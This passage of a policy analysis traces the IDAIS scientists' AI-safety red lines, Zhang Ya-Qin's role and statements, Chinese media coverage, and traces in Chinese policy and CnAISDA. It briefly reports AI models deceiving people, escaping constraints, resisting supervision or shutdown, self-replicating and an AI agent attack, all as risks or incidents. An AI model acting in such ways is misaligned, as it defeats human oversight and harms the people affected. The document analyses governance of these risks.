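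It is less clear what would happen after the repairs. The signatories wrote that delays are "not necessarily permanent", which suggests that the company could eventually publish the weights. But they also wanted identity checks for the models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities. If Heron were one of those models, the company could not follow both its original plan and the London recommendations, because identity checks would be useless once anyone could download it. Filtering the training data would not easily resolve this conflict. The signatories recommended filtering only for biology, and a model that can write and repair software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

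### Why this matters for Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep. A rule requiring identity checks would therefore burden Chinese developers more. An American developer could adopt the checks without changing how it distributes its best models, but a Chinese developer might have to delay or give up publishing its weights, which is how it attracts users around the world.

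People elsewhere who use these models would also be worse off. In Shanghai in 2026, the United Nations praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success" and said it wanted open models that developing countries can adapt. It also called for common approaches to testing and risk assessment. A short delay for testing would be compatible with both aims, unlike a lasting ban on publishing the most capable models.

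Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which weakens the case for long delays. By the time a Chinese company publishes a model like Heron, defenders may have had months to use a closed model with similar capabilities. But hospitals and water companies are often slow to install security patches, and attackers could keep using the published model for years.

China's own policy allows for controls. A governance plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference includes safety guidelines for open-source communities, although Concordia AI found it unclear who would carry them out.

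### The objection that nothing is binding

The main objection to all these proposals is that nobody has to follow them, since the scientists cannot commit their governments or employers. By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments, but Concordia AI found that their published accounts of carrying them out remained generic. The London signatories' answer was the legal compact, but they did not specify whether it would be an international treaty or a set of national agreements. Under national agreements, a company could move its release to a country with weaker rules.

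The other half of the objection is that verification methods are immature, so a government that signed a treaty could not be sure that others were obeying it. The Venice signatories agreed that the methods were immature, so they wanted funds to develop them. They argued that verification methods trusted around the world had allowed states to make specific agreements before, despite geopolitical tensions, and could do so again.

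This answer is more convincing for training than for finished models. Inspectors can count missiles, and they might be able to monitor the large data centres that train frontier AI. But anyone who has a finished model can copy its files, so inspectors could not confirm that a country had deleted every copy. A treaty could realistically cover large training runs and pre-release tests, but it would be of little use against open-weight models that were already public.

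Governments can also agree on a commitment before they know how to verify it. Xiao and Sun, two Chinese specialists in relations with the US, cite the November 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. They also argue that regular talks between experts reduce misjudgements even when they produce no treaty. Tsinghua University's Xiao Qian reports that Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI, two years after the previous official talks.

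## How his part was reported in China, what he says himself, and what effect is known

The IDAIS demands can only take effect in China if officials and companies there hear of them and take them seriously. Zhang's university has publicised his role, but independent Chinese journalists seem to have paid it little attention.

### Chinese coverage of the five meetings

Tsinghua AIR reported on the Ditchley Park, Venice and London meetings and printed each statement in Chinese and English. Its Chinese headlines for Venice and London name Bengio, Yao and Zhang but not Russell, the fourth founder. The Chinese article on Venice opens with Zhang and says he attended "together with" (联合) the other scientists, while the English version names him last of the four. Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, also favoured its own dean, putting Yao first in its report on London. The order of the names therefore doesn't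 show who did most of the work.

These reports are publicity, and AIR did not write all of them. A note on the Venice article credits the Safe AI Forum's public account, so AIR was reposting the organisers' text. The London articles by Tsinghua's AIR and IIIS summarise the statement in almost the same sentences, which suggests both institutes worked from one press release.

They also contain mistakes. Tsinghua AIR's English notice on Ditchley Park names Zhang as a convener in the headline but leaves him out of the text, and it appears to call Yao a professor at Berkeley. In the Chinese translation of the Ditchley Park statement that Tsinghua AIR printed, AI "will" (将) pose an existential risk in the coming decades, where the English has "may", so Chinese readers would have thought the signatories more certain than they were.

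There is no known AIR report on the Beijing or Shanghai meeting, the two held in China. The evidence that Zhang attended is also weakest for these two meetings.

The Chinese press covered the Shanghai meeting. Gu, writing for Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times, named Yao, Hinton, Bengio (who took part remotely) and Russell as participants and signatories. Gu also named these four when recalling the Beijing statement, and compared that statement to the magic headband that restrains the Monkey King in Chinese legend. Neither list includes Zhang.

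The business outlet Yicai was still covering the Beijing statement in September 2026, when it interviewed Zhang HongJiang, the Beijing academy's founding chairman. *专访张宏江* (2026) lists all five red lines and names Zhang HongJiang, Bengio and Hinton among the scientists who drew them up. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, he feared that AI had already crossed some of the lines. The damage worried him less than the fact that nobody had designed the model to do harm. The article is independent reporting that applies the red lines to current events, but it does not mention Zhang Ya-Qin.

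Journalists report Zhang Ya-Qin's views on AI risk but do not connect them to IDAIS. No known independent Chinese article presents him as a founder or signatory. Some may exist, because Chinese organisations and news outlets publish a great deal on WeChat, which search engines cover poorly.

### What Zhang says in his own name

Less than two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual conference where Chinese officials meet foreign executives and scholars. A research centre under the State Council, China's cabinet, hosts the forum, and one of the centre's deputy directors chaired Zhang's panel, according to the China Development Research Foundation (2024). Zhang therefore had a way to reach officials outside IDAIS.

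Yicai reported that Zhang wanted AI developers to spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, although he had twice signed statements calling for a third. He considered the risk from AI models still manageable, but expected it to rise quickly as AI moved from software into robots and living bodies.

In June 2024 he published a fuller account of his views, *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) ("Some views on the development of AI"). Most of this essay is about technology and markets, but it ends with five proposals for governance:

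- grade AI models by risk and limit the settings in which the most advanced may operate;
- label AI-generated content and tie every robot or AI agent to a responsible person or company;
- spend at least 10% of investment in large models on risk research;
- set red lines;
- coordinate internationally.

The 10% here is a share of all investment in large models, which could include data centres, so it is hard to compare with a third of research budgets. But Zhang repeated the figure in July at a forum in Shanghai, where Concordia AI recorded him asking for 10% of AI research and development. That is less than a third of the share he had signed for. In the essay, he gave no reason for the lower figure. He may have thought companies were more likely to accept it, and he sits on the boards of several. A third was probably not too radical for a Chinese audience, because Ji Weidong, a professor at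 Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported that share at the same forum.

In the essay, Zhang repeats two of the Beijing statement's five red lines, on self-improvement and on seeking power, almost word for word. He leaves out the lines on weapons, cyberattacks and deception, though an ellipsis after the second item suggests that he did not mean the list to be complete.

Zhang goes further on liability than the IDAIS statements do. The statements would make developers register their models and prove them safe, but they do not settle who pays when a robot injures somebody. His rule would make every robot the subordinate of a legal person, so a pedestrian hurt by a delivery robot would know whom to sue. The rule would help less with loss of control. A system that had copied itself to computers around the world might still have a legal owner, but that owner could not stop it.

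Zhang also expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task, later than many of his co-signatories do. He thinks it will arrive in 15 to 20 years. The Venice signatories wrote that experts expected such systems within decades and that many thought they would arrive "imminently". Zhang's longer timeline fits his view that present risks are manageable, since it leaves more time to prepare.

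Even so, he has voiced the gravest warnings. In his own speech at China's main AI conference, in Shanghai in July 2024, he spoke of loss of control and of existential risks from artificial general intelligence. Two months earlier, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), another joint text he co-wrote, had warned in the journal Science of an "irreversible loss of human control".

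By 2025 he sounded more worried about the risks and was less exact about remedies. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, recorded him calling for continued investment in research to define red lines, which suggests that he did not think the Beijing list had settled the matter. He also called for safety by design. In his editorial *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025) ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), written later that year for a Chinese science journal, he raised his rating of the risk that people would misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm from "low" to "medium". He warned that models were deceiving people, escaping constraints and resisting supervision, while the world's ability to govern AI was weakening. He called for more global cooperation and new forms of governance but gave no spending target or red lines.

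The editorial is mainly about the benefits of AI. Zhang expects AI to speed up drug discovery and basic science, and predicts that more than 10% of new cars will be able to drive themselves by 2030. He writes that the cost of running a model falls by 90% each year. He also predicts that about 80% of the AI ecosystem will be open source, and welcomes this because it spreads knowledge and makes it easier for newcomers to innovate. He does not mention that developers cannot recall a model once they have published it.

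The following April he signed the London statement, which recommends delaying the release of some open-weight models and checking the identity of people who use the most dangerous ones. He could hold both views if the restrictions applied to only a few models, but he is not known to have explained in any 2026 speech or interview how he would draw that boundary.

In Chinese debate, this puts him among those who want to develop AI quickly and control it at the same time. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued in Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026) that failing to develop AI would be the greatest danger, and that nobody should halt progress in pursuit of absolute safety. Zhang doesn't call for a slowdown in his essay or editorial either, but unlike Gong, he treats the possible loss of control as a reason to set limits now.

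### Presenting the red lines to officials

The scientists have presented their proposals to Chinese officials at least twice, in Beijing and in Shanghai. More is known about the Beijing presentation, where the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But this is the organisers' own account, and it doesn't name or quote the officials. Their enthusiasm may have been politeness to distinguished guests.

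The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* described the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". This is the newspaper's own interpretation, as it quoted no official in support. It is reasonable for the forum, since senior officials would be unlikely to meet a group of foreign scientists in Beijing if their government objected to the event. It is weaker for the outcomes, because the scientists had agreed on their text the day before, and officials may attend a meeting just to find out what the participants think. Neither account mentions Zhang Ya-Qin.

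Later that month Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, had a chance to take up the red lines in public when he gave a keynote speech at the China Development Forum, where Zhang spoke the same day. According to AI Safety in China, Wu acknowledged that AI could threaten humanity's common interests but repeated China's existing official positions and revealed no new ones. This suggests that any private enthusiasm had not yet become policy. It does not rule out a later effect, since governments rarely change course in two weeks.

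### IDAIS wording in a Chinese institution

The clearest trace of the statements is in the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing research institutes that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. It debuted in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints part of a document from the launch in English and Chinese. Several phrases in the document closely resemble the IDAIS statements.

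| IDAIS statement | CnAISDA document in English | CnAISDA document in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" | 遏制危险模型分发和运营 ("curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models") |
| Venice: "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" | 进一步建立科学共识 ("further build scientific consensus"), as in the Venice translation |
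| Venice: "advance testing, research and standards-setting" | "accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" | 推进测评、研究和标准制定工作, as in the Venice translation |
| Venice: "early-warning thresholds" | "early warning thresholds" | 预警 ("early warning"), with no mention of thresholds |

Singer and colleagues trace the third phrase to the functions Britain set out for its AI safety institute in 2023. This source could explain the idea but is unlikely to explain the Chinese wording, which matches the official translation of the Venice statement character for character. Whoever wrote the document had very probably read the IDAIS texts or worked from a common draft.

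The language probably matches because some of the same people were involved. CnAISDA's leaders include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and Fu Ying has been its main public advocate. All four have signed IDAIS statements. They could have reused language they had already agreed to, so the match does not show that the statements persuaded anyone new. However, Fu says CnAISDA has government support, and an official of China's main economic planning agency has confirmed this. The government was therefore at least willing to let these ideas represent China abroad.

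Zhang is not among the leaders Singer and colleagues name. He sits on the academic committee of Xue's Tsinghua institute, which co-hosted the launch, and he was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report. These positions connect him to the people behind CnAISDA but are not evidence that he helped create it.

CnAISDA also may not be able to do much inside China. In 2025, the same three analysts reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Unlike the British institute, it was not set up to test AI models. Its name also changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The missing thresholds in the Chinese document could be another such adjustment, or just a loose translation. Either way, the IDAIS wording appears in a document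 written for an international audience, and no rule for Chinese companies is known to contain it.

### Similar ideas in government policy

China's leaders have since used language much like that of the statements. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi Jinping repeated the list at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and said AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

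Singer and colleagues took the Politburo's wording as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership. But most of this language is older than IDAIS. Official ethical norms published in 2021 already called for AI to always be under human control. In July 2023, three months before the scientists first met at Ditchley Park, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI needed risk warning and response mechanisms and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The speech is included in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute.

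Xue chaired the committee that published the 2021 norms, and he was advising the government on human control of AI years before he signed an IDAIS statement. Ideas may therefore have passed from Chinese policy circles to IDAIS as well as the other way, which makes the influence of IDAIS harder to judge.

Some shared terms also have different meanings. China Daily (2025) reported that officials at a November 2025 conference called for "red lines and high lines" in law, alongside ethical guidelines and technical standards. Chinese officials use "red line" for any limit that nobody may cross, including the minimum area of farmland, so the phrase alone is not evidence of the Beijing statement's influence. The same is true of "global public good". Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, presents the phrase as China's position and uses it to argue that a few nations should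 not monopolise the governance of AI risk. The Venice signatories used it to argue that global risks need global governance, and did not accuse a few countries of dominating the subject.

A framework published in September 2026 comes closer to the Beijing red lines. According to MIRI, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity used it to warn of recursive self-improvement, deception, resistance to shutdown and models that break out of containment. The body could easily have reached these conclusions without the scientists, since it was drawing on industry reports of such behaviour, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed serious incidents by then.

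The state media do not credit them either. Xinhua's commentary on Xi's 2026 speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), traces China's approach to Xi's leadership and to the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and does not mention IDAIS. The omission is weak evidence, because official media would probably credit the leadership in any case. But the timing supports Xinhua's account, because the foreign ministry published the initiative before the Ditchley Park statement was released.

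Analysts who follow Chinese policy doubt that AI safety has become a priority in its own right. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found it rising on Beijing's agenda but still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. According to AI Frontiers, safety comes second to economic growth, and CnAISDA has taken little substantive action. At a Beijing forum covered by Xinhua (2025), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that governments had yet to give much attention or respect to scientists' initiatives on military AI. Xiao was speaking about governments in general, not IDAIS, but the obstacles Xiao described, geopolitical strain and competing national interests, also apply to IDAIS.

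Any effect of Zhang's own proposals is even harder to find. The Chinese government has given him the Friendship Award, its highest honour for foreign experts, but the citation that Tsinghua AIR printed is for his contributions to engineering and the training of scientists, not for work on AI safety. China had already introduced a labelling rule for synthetic media in 2022 when he called for AI-generated content to be labelled. The effect of his 10% target would be easier to trace, because few governments tell companies what share of their research money to spend on safety, but China is not known to have adopted such a rule.
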